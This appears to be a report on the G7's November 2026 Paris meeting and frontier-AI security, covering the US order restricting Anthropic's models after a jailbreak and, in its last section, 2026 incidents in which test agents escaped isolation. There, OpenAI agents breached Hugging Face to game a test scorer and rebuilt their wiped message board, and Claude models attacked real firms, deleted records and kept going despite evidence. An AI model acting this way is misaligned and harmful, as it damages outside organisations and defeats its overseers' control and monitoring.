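# The G7 foreign ministers' Paris meeting on frontier AI and international security, November 2026

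## The meeting, its participants and what the G7 can decide

The G7 foreign ministers met in Paris on 9 and 10 November 2026 and discussed the wars in Ukraine and Iran, many regional crises, and the security risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. France chaired the meeting because it held the G7 presidency in 2026, and it gave AI a separate session. On 11 November, the French foreign ministry published the ministers' joint declaration (France Diplomatie, *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers Meeting in Paris*, 2026). According to a Japanese news report on the declaration (日本時事新聞, *G7外相がパリで共同宣言*, 2026), the ministers acknowledged what frontier models offer science and the economy. They also warned that malicious states and other actors could use the models for cyberattacks, for crime, or to obtain chemical, biological, radiological,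 nuclear and explosive capabilities. They agreed to continue the discussion through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI that Japan launched in 2023.

### An informal group with a rotating chair

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. Global Affairs Canada's *Minister Anand to participate in G7 Foreign Ministers’ Meeting in France* (2026) calls it "an informal group". It has no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or voting procedure. Its members act by consensus, and each government has to carry out what they agree on with its own laws and budget.

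The heads of state and government meet once a year at a summit. Around the summit, ministers hold meetings by subject, which officials call tracks. The 2026 calendar from AFNU (2026), the French United Nations association, lists separate meetings for foreign affairs, environment, development, trade, finance, digital policy and the interior. Foreign ministers handle wars, sanctions and relations with countries outside the group. Much of their work is discussion, and Global Affairs Canada describes their meetings as a forum for "frank and open discussions".

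The foreign ministers also meet more often than most of their colleagues. France Diplomatie's press kit for the March meeting lists informal gatherings beside the Munich Security Conference in February and the UN General Assembly in September, the leaders' summit at Évian in June, and two full ministerial meetings. The first ministerial meeting took place on 26 and 27 March at the Abbaye des Vaux-de-Cernay, outside Paris. France Diplomatie's *Foreign Ministers’ Meeting of G7 Member States at the Abbaye des Vaux-de-Cernay* (2026) presented it as a step towards the summit. France planned the second, in November, to review the work of the G7's expert groups during the year. By then the leaders had made their pledges on AI at Évian, and the foreign ministers were following up.

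The G7 presidency passes to another member each year, and the country that holds it proposes the topics, invites the guests and steers the drafting. At Munich the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told his counterparts France's priorities for its year. France Diplomatie's *G7 Foreign Ministers’ meeting on the sidelines of the Munich Security Conference* (2026) lists two key priorities, the large imbalances in the world economy and an overhaul of international partnerships, neither of which is about AI. Canada held the presidency the year before and chose different subjects. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement of G7 Foreign Ministers’ Meeting in the Niagara Region* (2025) records that the guests joined the ministers that November to discuss maritime security, critical minerals, economic resilience and energy security.

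Other members can also add topics to the programme if the chair agrees. Italy's foreign minister, Antonio Tajani, asked for a discussion of hybrid attacks on Europe and afterwards thanked Barrot for accepting, according to Italian Network's *G7 ESTERI FRANCE* (2026). The United States takes over the presidency in 2027, as CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) noted in May. An American chair will therefore inherit any issues the Paris meeting deferred.

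### Declarations, chair's statements and treaties

All the participating ministers must agree to the text of a joint declaration. The Paris declaration opens "We, the G7 Foreign Ministers", and everything after that had to be acceptable to Washington as well as to Paris and Tokyo. One determined objection is usually enough to soften or remove a line. The declaration is a political commitment, so a government that ignores it may embarrass itself and annoy its partners, but no court can enforce it. Nothing signed or published at a G7 meeting of this kind is a treaty, which would create obligations in international law and, in many countries, need parliament's approval before ratification.

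A chair's statement is weaker than a joint declaration, because the presiding country issues it in its own name and the others need not endorse every word. France had used this form for AI three weeks earlier, when it convened the G7's digital ministers online on 20 October. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) examines the wording of that statement in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明*. The statement attributes only to the French presidency the view that the opportunities and risks of frontier AI are global by nature. It records that members examined several ways to improve their coordination, including a dedicated high-level group to connect the different tracks when something serious happens, but they did not decide to set one up. A chair's statement lets the chair put such an idea on record before the others have accepted it.

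The same ministers had agreed a full declaration when they met in Paris on 29 May. In it, all the members recognized that malicious actors may misuse AI in cyber activity and in developing chemical, biological and radiological capabilities, and they committed to a "pro-innovation approach" to those risks. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto keeps the text in its archive.

The form of the foreign ministers' text was unclear until late. On the opening day, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *G7 talks in Paris to focus on unresolved global crises* that the French hosts had already signalled there would be no joint communiqué. The following day, Barrot announced that the ministers had adopted a 12-page statement. It was still unpublished late that night, according to Jiji Press (2026) in *G7 Foreign Ministers Adopt Statement Addressing Ukraine*. The next day, Britain's foreign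 ministry (FCDO) released the same text as the French, under the title *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris* (2026). Agreement was not assured, since a meeting of the G20's foreign ministers in Atlanta just over a week before had produced little consensus on the major issues, according to the Associated Press.

Much of the declaration records positions, with the ministers having "reaffirmed", "condemned" or "taken stock". They also "decided to step up" their financial and material support for Ukraine's energy system through the winter, and launched a network of ports against drug smuggling with Brazil and South Korea. Broadly, the G7 can promise money, coordinate sanctions that each member then imposes separately, and start joint projects. On frontier AI the ministers promised further discussion, a modest commitment by comparison.

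### Why frontier AI is a matter for foreign ministers

A model counts as frontier AI only while few others match it, so a G7 text on "frontier models" covers different systems from one year to the next. Frontier models are also general-purpose. The same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and carry out a series of tasks on a computer, and its developer cannot easily separate the useful applications from the dangerous ones.

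Digital ministers deal with developers, technical standards and the rules for putting products on the market, but several of the risks fall outside that remit. When a state uses AI in a cyberattack, the response is diplomatic and can range from publicly naming the attacker to imposing sanctions. The G7's foreign affairs track already has a body for such questions, the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, one of four existing channels that 春夏冬 found in a footnote to the October statement. Foreign ministries have also long worked to stop the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a model that helps someone build one falls within that work. Dependence on foreign suppliers is another such risk. In the week before the Évian summit, President Donald Trump told the American developer Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models, as iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported.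 The headline of Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) shows how some allies took it, and the leaders went on to discuss a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries access. Finally, a model built in one country can cause damage in a second while running on computers in a third, and the governments concerned then have to tell each other what they know. The October chair's statement called for a coordinated approach to sharing such information.

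### Who came, and in what circumstances

Barrot chaired the meeting. The other ministers were Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, Anita Anand of Canada, Johann Wadephul of Germany, Tajani of Italy, Toshimitsu Motegi of Japan and Ed Miliband of the United Kingdom. LaPresse's *G7 ministri Esteri a Parigi, Tajani accolto da Barrot* (2026) reported Tajani's arrival on the first day. He also met Miliband separately in Paris. Motegi gave his own press conference at the end. The declaration also lists the European Union's High Representative, by title only. Kaja Kallas held that post at the March meeting, where she spoke to the press, according to a transcript from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, titled *G7 Foreign Affairs Ministers meeting* (2026).

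For part of the programme, France also invited the foreign ministers of Ukraine, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and South Korea, and the head of the World Food Programme. The Ukrainian minister, Andrii Sybiha, posed with the G7 ministers for the group photograph on 10 November.

France moved the meeting from Marseille to Paris, according to EconoTimes' *Anita Anand to Lead G7 Talks on Russia's War on Ukraine* (2026), which cites Reuters. There it coincided with the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference of governments, international organisations, companies and campaign groups. The ministers were therefore in Paris on 9 November, when governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at the Élysée Palace. The declaration is separate from the G7, and the United States did not join it.

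Rubio came to the two-day meeting on his first trip abroad since Trump's Republican Party lost control of Congress in the previous week's midterm elections. The Associated Press expected the other ministers to ask him whether the United States would now change course on AI, Ukraine, Iran and energy, but saw little sign that the result would alter Trump's strategy. Rubio told reporters, according to Jiji Press, that the main factor in US foreign policy "has always been and will remain the president of the United States".

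### How much of the agenda was AI

Before the meeting, officials and reporters presented AI as a prominent topic. In its preview, *Overcoming global challenges with strong partners*, the German Federal Foreign Office named three urgent issues: Russia's war against Ukraine, the crisis in the Middle East, and the opportunities and risks of AI. Canada announced that Anand would lead the discussions of AI, Haiti, Ukraine and hybrid threats. The Associated Press named AI as one of four subjects that would dominate the talks.

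AI had one session in a much wider programme. The Italian foreign ministry's note, which Italian Network reprinted, lists a session on Ukraine and others on the Middle East, Sudan, the Horn of Africa, Haiti, Cuba, Venezuela and the Indo-Pacific. At Italy's request, the ministers also discussed hybrid warfare, meaning hostile acts short of open war. The ministry cited recent attacks on air traffic, supermarkets and blood transfusion centres as examples.

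The declaration divides up in much the same way. 日本時事新聞 lists 17 headings in the order of the text. The first eight are countries and regions:

- Ukraine, the Middle East, the Indo-Pacific, Sudan, the Horn of Africa, Haiti, Cuba and Venezuela.

The other nine are themes:

- UN reform and humanitarian aid, food security, forced displacement, hybrid activities, organised crime, maritime and port security, satellite infrastructure, frontier models, and economic security with critical minerals.

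Frontier models come sixteenth among the headings. Counting headings is a crude measure, and some of the others overlap with AI. Motegi, for instance, spoke of cooperation on emerging technology together with measures against the theft of crypto assets, a suspected source of money for North Korea's weapons programmes. Still, the order matches the press coverage, most of which led with Ukraine, Iran or China. A Turkish report, Haberler's *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi* (2026), was unusual in having a headline about AI.

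### Timeline, June to November 2026

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Week before the Évian summit | Trump tells Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models. |
| 15–17 June | G7 leaders meet at Évian, pledge closer coordination on AI and discuss the trusted partners scheme. |
| 2 October | The Hiroshima AI Process publishes reports from 31 organisations under the second version of its voluntary reporting framework, up from 19 in the first round. |
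| 20 October | G7 digital ministers meet online; France issues a chair's statement on the security of frontier AI models. |
| 3 November | US midterm elections; the Republicans lose control of Congress. |
| 9 November | The foreign ministers' meeting opens in Paris. Governments and companies sign the Paris Call at the Élysée. |
| 10 November | The meeting ends; Barrot announces a 12-page statement. |
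| 11 November | The French and British foreign ministries publish the joint declaration. |

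## The Évian summit of June 2026 and access to American models

The G7 leaders met at Évian-les-Bains, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026 and spent part of the last day on AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined them for a working lunch. Three days before the summit opened, the US government had ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its two newest models, so the leaders discussed access to such models as much as their safety.

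### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and writing code that exploits them, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests for help with hacking. A user who got past all the safeguards, known as jailbreaking, would have access to Mythos 5's abilities.

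Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House. Amazon's contact in the administration was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

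At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model, whether abroad or inside the United States, with immediate effect. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept running.

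On 26 June the US government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, but which interrupts harmless programming work more often. The company also made four commitments to Washington: earlier access for government testers before a release, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a common industry standard. Allied governments, whose citizens had also lost access to the models, were not party to these commitments.

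### The legal instrument

Lutnick acted under export control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department privately send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that an ordinary rule requires. Commerce had often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. But those letters named particular buyers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented. The order was also the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

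The order could reach people inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports", which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's home country.

It is doubtful that the export rules apply to a chatbot, for two reasons given in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* First, Lutnick relied on a section of the regulations about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but he applied it to nationals of every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models served. Second, someone in Lyon who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and using a model over the internet looks much the same.

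The department could reply that access may eventually give away some of the technology, because a rival can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own system on the answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this reply is weak, because the same regulations exempt compiled software from the deemed-export rule even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. A lawsuit filed on 23 June also disputed that access is a release of technology. A week later Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). His letter ended the restriction but did not settle whether he had the power to impose it, which leaves an uncertainty for foreign governments deciding how far to rely on American models.

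### Washington's reasons and Anthropic's answer

The administration said it acted for national security reasons but gave little detail in public. According to Gizmodo, Lutnick's letter cited "an unacceptable risk" that military-intelligence users would obtain the models and did not mention cybersecurity. Officials told Anthropic about the jailbreak orally. On 18 June, House members from both parties wrote to ask why the administration had acted and whether other companies should expect the same (Duncan, 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*).

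There is still a serious case for the order, much of it based on Anthropic's own descriptions of its models. The company says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It had released the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with safeguards that it admitted could never be perfect. An official who learns on a Friday that someone has bypassed those safeguards cannot know how far the bypass goes. A restriction can be reversed in a fortnight, unlike a successful attack on a bank or a power grid. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes an early reaction from the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who had little sympathy for the company. He wrote that a company whose own publicity keeps likening its product to a weapon should expect officials to believe it sooner or later.

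Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and unlocked nothing dangerous. It gave the same tasks to other models, and several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese developer Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If the other models can do the same work, removing Fable 5 did very little to hinder attackers. Anthropic was testing its own product and badly wanted it back on sale. But it also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

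Nationality is also an odd way to identify dangerous users. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, yet the order would have let Americans use the model if Anthropic had been able to distinguish them from foreigners. Dean Ball, who briefly advised the Trump administration on AI, could not understand why a government willing to export advanced chips to China would keep the best American models from Britain.

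Some in the industry suspected that Washington had restricted Anthropic out of a grudge. The suspicion was understandable, since in February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. But Washington also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it did so through a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts". It objected to how this decision was made.

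### The lunch on 17 June

Before Évian, G7 leaders had given company executives a formal place at a summit only once, with internet executives at Deauville in 2011, according to Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*. France's guests at Évian included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose newest models were still switched off. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, notes that the head of an AI company from each G7 member attended, as did one from India, and reads the guest list as a sign that the other G7 members did not want to depend on the United States.

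Trump sat between Altman and Hassabis. He had brought Lutnick, Bessent and Secretary of State Rubio. The Americans discussed leading an effort to coordinate AI standards worldwide (Axios, *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*, 2026). Altman asked for an international forum where countries could draw up the rules. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," he told the leaders. After the meeting, Trump said his government's negotiations with Anthropic were "going fine" (Holland, *Trump says negotiations with Anthropic are ‘going fine’*, 2026).

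The executives and the politicians broadly agreed that governments should set rules. Macron wanted international regulation, partly to keep advanced systems away from authoritarian regimes and from individuals who could threaten cybersecurity. Washington's stated worry was similar, but France counted itself among the countries to protect, while the June order had treated French users the same as everyone else outside the United States.

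### The trusted partners idea

The trusted partners scheme was meant to close that gap. Almost everything known about it comes from unnamed diplomats. The Financial Times reported it first. Three diplomatic sources then described it to Reuters, whose account appears in GMA News' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*. Representatives of several countries had raised wider access with the Americans, mainly with Lutnick, around the opening dinner on Monday 15 June. The partners, which could be countries or companies, would use the models to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks from rivals such as China.

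It is hard to say who came up with the formula. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that Macron led the talks and discussed options with Amodei directly. Axios reports that Lutnick, who had signed the order five days earlier, ran meetings on the sidelines about how to widen access. Al Majalla's commentary *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* treats the formula as a compromise that belonged to neither side, which seems about right. The White House said only that it had an open line of communication with its allies and remained committed to addressing the security concerns about Anthropic's model.

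The conditions for access are even less clear. None of these accounts includes a test that a country would have to pass, a list of models, or a promise of notice before access ended. The effects would also depend on whether Washington approved countries or companies. Approving France as a whole would presumably make the French government answerable for how hospitals, banks and start-ups used the model, whereas approving companies one by one would let Washington decide which French firms got the best tools.

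Anthropic had already been running something like the second version. Before the order, selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including health care, power, water and communications providers, had used Mythos to scan their own systems for weaknesses. The European Union was also asking for access, to study what the model could do. The order interrupted the kind of arrangement the diplomats were now trying to negotiate.

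### The European reply

The National (2026) reported that European leaders expected to avoid the feud between Trump and Anthropic at Évian and to lobby for Europe to count as a trusted partner rather than attack the order. It quoted diplomats who called the talks "delicate and evolving".

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued for access at the lunch by pointing to shared risk. "We use each other's trusted technology, and our financial systems are interconnected," she said, according to Payne and Brice's report. If a European bank fails because it could not find the flaws in its software, American banks that trade with it are in trouble too. Keeping a defensive tool from an ally therefore weakens one's own defences. She did not ask for untested models. "We test planes before flying them," she said, and she offered aviation safety, where both sides lead the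 world, as the pattern for working together on AI. She also praised American moves to make companies behave responsibly when they introduce powerful models.

Macron argued that sharing Mythos more widely was in Washington's own commercial interest, because nobody would buy American AI if they feared that it could be shut off at any moment. Stargardter reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that he expected progress in the coming weeks. Macron's argument has some force, because the Trump administration has had a programme since July 2025 to sell complete packages of American AI to allies. Ball told Axios that the order showed the strategy behind that programme no longer mattered to the people making decisions.

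The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that Europe had to engage with Washington to keep the benefits of the technology open to all countries. The alternative was to build more at home. The Commission had recently announced plans for AI "gigafactories" and other large computing centres, and had proposed laws to support European cloud, chip and AI companies. Critics told Reuters that Europe was years behind. Even if they were too pessimistic, computing centres that would open in a few years could not help a hospital that suddenly lost its security software. In the short run, the Europeans needed dependable access to American models, which only Washington could give them.

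### What became of the scheme

Macron got his progress within two weeks, but not through the trusted partners scheme. Once the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its users around the world, so the scheme was no longer urgently needed. American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to expand access to its other partners in the United States and abroad.

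By the time The Information published *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, Washington was using the same name, "trusted partner", for a programme that let companies use the most advanced models before their public release. The rules for membership were unclear to people outside the administration. The diplomats at Évian had wanted allies to have the models that Americans had, but this programme gives early access to chosen companies, and a government in Paris or Tokyo benefits only if a company it relies on is admitted.

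Britain's access also came into question. Its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. In September the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute did, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The White House had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain thus regained its early access a month before the Paris meeting, but the US government could reverse that decision, as it could the lifting of the June order.

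### What the leaders agreed, and what passed to the foreign ministers

The leaders issued nine documents at Évian, containing 182 commitments according to Kirton's *The G7 Evian Summit’s Strong Performance* (2026). The documents included separate texts on cancer, Ebola, critical minerals and drug smuggling, but none on AI. The leaders explored common principles on access to advanced AI systems but did not agree on a joint declaration, according to DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026).

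The leaders' agreement on frontier AI takes up one paragraph of the G7's *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), which is mostly about trade and economic imbalances. That paragraph contains two requests and an encouragement, and does not mention trusted partners, export controls or access. A second document, the G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026), deals with chatbots and children.

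| Outcome at Évian | Form | Who was to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discuss the opportunities and risks of AI, including in finance, with attention to productivity and jobs | Leaders' statement | Finance ministers and central bank governors, with financial supervisors, banks and technology companies |
| Share more information and identify best practices in light of frontier models | Leaders' statement | The G7 cyber expert group |
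| Hold further dialogue on cybersecurity | Leaders' statement, as an encouragement | Cybersecurity agencies and "relevant institutions in existing G7 groups" |
| Make conversational AI safer for children | Leaders' call on minors | Companies, governments and the ministers who had adopted the G7's principles on the subject |
| Give trusted partners access to American models | Discussion only | Nobody named |
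| Build a platform for common AI standards among democracies | Macron's announcement | "Several democratic powers", not named |

Bitter credits the leaders with a broader, unanimous agreement on impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. Those words come from the call on minors, where they apply only to measuring the effect on children's safety, and the leaders made no such promise about cyberattacks or weapons.

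The leaders' paragraph on frontier AI does not mention foreign ministers. The nearest thing to a task for them is its encouragement of dialogue in existing G7 groups, because the Ise-Shima Cyber Group belongs to their track. They had no mandate on frontier AI comparable to the one they had on drug smuggling. On that subject the leaders adopted a full declaration with 25 commitments and the support of Brazil and South Korea, and in November the foreign ministers launched their network of ports with the same two countries. France, as chair, put frontier AI on the ministers' agenda, but the leaders had agreed no text on the question that had mattered most at Évian, which was whether an ally could count on keeping a model it had come to depend on.

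## The AI security incidents of 2026 and the first official responses

Between the Évian summit and the Paris meeting, four American developers disclosed that their own models had broken into other organisations' computers. In each case the developer or a contractor was testing how well the model could hack. OpenAI disclosed its case on 21 July, and Anthropic, Meta and Google followed over the next two months. In October the G7's finance ministers planned emergency exercises on AI, and its digital ministers discussed how governments should tell each other about such incidents.

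### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In the week of 13 July, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, discovered that an intruder had spent the weekend inside part of its internal systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack carried out from start to finish by AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks on a computer by themselves. The company had gone to the police but did not know whose agents they were.

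The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure what they could do. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but failed at both. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI's security staff received an alert on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public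 on 21 July.

The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and some tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents found a shortcut to the flags within hours, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to reject flags obtained that way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for ready-made solutions, though it agrees that worries about the scorer led many agents to continue. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check they feared, so the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

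Some of the behaviour may have come from training. Some training runs had rewarded agents after they got round broken tools or copied an answer they were supposed to work out, and rewards make a model more likely to repeat what it did. OpenAI presents this as a contributing factor and does not claim to have found the whole cause.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also obtained passwords, other credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers the public, though on 16 July it was still checking whether customers' data was affected. The agents then attacked OpenAI's systems, where they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator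 access to part of its cloud systems. They had also entered an account on another service and the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. An internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity knocked out the system that hosted the board. Security staff rebuilt the system, wiping the board, and resumed testing. The agents had a new board running by 8 July. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

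METR took no payment for its inquiry, and OpenAI gave the three researchers more than a thousand complete transcripts. But they had only six days on site, OpenAI could redact what they published, and there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". They did not examine the later break-in at OpenAI. OpenAI's own report is the evidence for that break-in and for most of the damage figures. Hugging Face's disclosure, which the company wrote before it knew who was responsible, does support the outline of events.

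### The Claude, Meta and Gemini incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three break-ins by its Claude models. In September Anthropic added a fourth, from January, which the first review had missed. An outside company, Irregular, had built all the tests. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

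In the most damaging case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It took credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data and, according to the September account, deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in Python's main public software library. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. In the January case, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties after it could not abort its task. By 30 July Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations in the first group, and neither had noticed anything.

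In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the field's word for whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It had told the models they were in a simulation, and they had believed it. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September after a closer study, in which it re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says its models have two faults. They tend to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and they are reckless about harm while pursuing a task.

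The re-runs also undermined the one encouraging part of the July account. The research model had stopped its attack when it recognized that its target was real, which Anthropic took as a hint that newer models behave better. When researchers repeated the run, the model usually kept attacking. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The later models did better, but at that rate they still need other safeguards.

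Anthropic points out that its released models have cyber safeguards that were switched off in the tests, and that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. It found no attempt at concealment, no cooperation between agents and no aim beyond the assigned exercise. The safeguards are reassuring about ordinary users but less so about developers' own testing, where they have to be off to find out what the models can do. One type of monitor that Anthropic tried, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

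Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's service, and blamed a configuration error by Irregular. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Irregular as calling it the same problem Anthropic had disclosed. Less certain details come from The Information, which cited unnamed sources in reporting that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered the other company's internal systems.

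Google's case was the last to become public, although it dated from May. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that Gemini models had gained access to three companies' servers during a test by Irregular, and Google then confirmed it. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, writes that the models reportedly took no data and attributes the episode to human error.

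One contractor was behind the tests at three competing developers, and its mistakes exposed outsiders to the most capable models of all three. Because they shared a supplier, the number of companies involved is little evidence of how often models behave like this. A faulty connection does not explain every incident, however. On 4 August Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

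| Model and tester | When it happened | When it became public | Cause | Known harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI models, tested by OpenAI | July | 16 July (attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Agents got round their isolation while trying to cheat | Code run on 41 Hugging Face servers; credentials, internal data and four code repositories taken |
| Claude models, in tests built by Irregular | January, and from April | 30 July and 9 September | Internet left open by mistake; reckless behaviour by the models | Data and credentials taken, records deleted, malicious code on 15 systems |
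| Claude Mythos 5, tested by the UK AI Security Institute | By August | 4 August | Unauthorised actions with permitted internet access | Not specified by Anthropic |
| Meta model, tested by Irregular | By August | 5 August | Internet left open by mistake | Flaw exploited in another company's service |
| Gemini models, tested by Irregular | May | September | Faulty test set-up | Access to three companies' servers; reportedly no data taken |

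### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse occurs when a person uses an AI model to do harm, and the model may be working exactly as its user wants. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside what its operators intend and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Governments can respond to misuse by keeping dangerous abilities away from certain users and by pursuing those who obtain them anyway. Neither measure helps when a reputable company loses control of a system without intending any harm.

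None of the incidents in the table was misuse. The people running the tests wanted the models to hack, but only inside an exercise. It is less clear whether the cases amount to loss of control. OpenAI's comes closest, because its staff tried to correct the problem in early July and the agents were back within days, though the staff did not yet understand the problem. Once they did, they began shutting the tests down, and I know of nothing in either report to suggest that the agents could have prevented the shutdown.

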